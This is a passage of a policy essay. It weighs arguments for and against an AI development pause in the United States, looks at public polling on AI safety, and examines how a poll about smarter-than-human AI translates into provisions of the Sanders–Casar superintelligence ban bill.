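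Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that even people who care only about catastrophe should oppose a pause. He was responding to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

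Leicht expects a pause to attract the Democratic left and the populist Republican right, but few of the moderates needed to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If such a coalition won, groups worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies would settle the details, because they have more members and lobbyists than groups worried about catastrophe. He thinks they would probably accept a pause in America alone. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and development would resume with fewer democratic checks.

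He also denies that a failed demand helps moderates. In climate policy, a moderate can adopt a weaker version of what radicals want and still reduce emissions, but a weaker pause could make AI more dangerous. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman condemned the data centre bill within hours and proposed no weaker version.

Leicht thought that condemning a moratorium could become an easy way for moderates to look sensible, but several candidates who won governorships in autumn 2026, including Amy Acton in Ohio, had promised one. He was largely right about who would set the terms, since none of Acton's conditions concerns the dangers of AI models. The Sanders and Casar bill fits his account less well, because it includes reviews of AI models and a commitment to seek international agreements. But it is the sponsors' draft, and other groups have not yet bargained over it.

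*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026), a pause supporter's reply, objects that Leicht assumes a stable political climate when concern about AI is growing faster than concern about any other issue. It predicts that national security officials would resist a purely American pause, and that the president would veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this scenario requires a movement strong enough to push a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it for months or years.

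The reply has a better objection to Leicht's own plan, which would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent audits, and finally add narrow rules for the problems the audits revealed. What should happen if the audits showed that only a worldwide pause could make the risk acceptable? Leicht did not address this in his answer. Moderates generally face this problem, because safety standards achieve little unless a government is prepared to refuse a system that fails them.

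The AI Policy Institute, whose polls advocates often quote, also presents its June survey as support for standards, not for a ban. A supporter of a pause can reply that polls record what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them, and that campaigns exist to change people's minds. That is a fair defence of asking for a pause, but a supporter who uses it gives up the claim that the public already wants one.

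Advocates can still ask for more than reporting rules and keep majority support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Support would probably be lower if the questions offered an alternative or mentioned a drawback, but even a 20-point drop would leave a majority in favor of letting the government block risky systems.

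### Starting from jobs, children and fairness

Some advocates would start with what already worries people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, who expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns of extinction, says advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Segerie is also interested in this approach, but notes that hardly anyone has studied which arguments lead people from everyday concerns to worrying about catastrophic risk.

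Leicht objects that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will drop the danger of extinction, the concern that brought AI safety advocates into politics. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. Such a movement would also draw little public attention away from existential risk, since that message scored lowest in the Seismic Foundation's test.

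Whether Leicht or McCoy is right depends on the law the campaign produces. Age checks for chatbots or higher electricity charges for data centres would satisfy many people without changing how any company trains its most advanced models. But a law that required tests for harm to children and for loss of control would serve both groups and create an office whose powers Congress could later extend. Complaints about fairness may fit best, because people who resent a few rich companies for reshaping society without their consent are already thinking about the companies that build frontier models.

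### Turning a poll answer into a law

In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies "should not build" AI "smarter than humans" until they can "demonstrate they can control" it. The agree/disagree format probably inflated the result, but even if all 82% meant it, a legislator acting on their view would still have to decide most of what the law does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives one set of answers.

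| Words in the poll | What they leave open | What the Sanders and Casar bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| "smarter than humans" | At which tasks, and by how much | Cover systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| "build" | Whether a company may train a system in order to test it | Prohibit both development and deployment |
| "demonstrate" | To whom, and by what test | Have a new federal agency review other advanced AI, with no exemption for superintelligence |
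| "control" | Whether it means shutdown on command, obedience or protection from misuse | Have the agency supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown |
| "should not" | What happens to a company that does | Impose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

The bill's threshold may be lower than the one people had in mind when they agreed with the poll statement. A system that matches people at many tasks is closer to "expert-level AI" in Bryson Gillette's survey than to "superhuman AI", and only 17% of respondents wanted expert-level AI never to be developed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Many of the 82% were probably imagining a future machine, and might not have agreed to outlaw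 a product they already use.

People who want superintelligence banned until it is shown to be controllable have not agreed to a permanent ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes the bill's ban on superintelligence as permanent. Only the pause on other advanced AI would end once a regulator had set safety rules. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill as going too far, although he wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause of several years may be necessary.

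A March draft of the data centre bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted scientists and technology leaders who would keep a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Because of the buy-in condition, polls would help determine when to lift a ban. The June statement requires only that companies show they have control, and gives the public no role in the decision.

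Public support for stronger AI measures also doesn't settle whether America should act alone. In a May Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% preferred that America act independently.

A licensing law would fit the statement best. A company can't easily show that it controls a system it hasn't built, so the law would have to work in stages. Before training a much more capable model, a developer would give a regulator evidence that it could control its previous model, and the regulator could refuse permission. A demanding regulator might in effect impose a pause, because AI companies do not claim to know how to control superintelligence, but a lenient one might approve every application.

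Sanders and Casar could cite the 82%, but so could sponsors of much milder bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would cover systems that match or exceed human thinking in most fields and might change themselves to escape control. Segerie describes these evaluations as mandatory before deployment, so a company could still build a system before it was evaluated. The White House could say the outside audits in its voluntary accord provide the demonstration that voters want. A company could point to its own safety tests, since the statement doesn't specify who has to be convinced.

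A question about an actual bill leaves less room for dispute about what the public supports. In the same survey, AIPI named the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, explained that it would protect AI workers who report dangers to the government, and gave arguments for and against it. It found 69% in favour and 14% opposed. Support was 13 percentage points lower than for the statement about smarter-than-human AI, but a member of Congress who votes for the act knows which measure those 69% supported.
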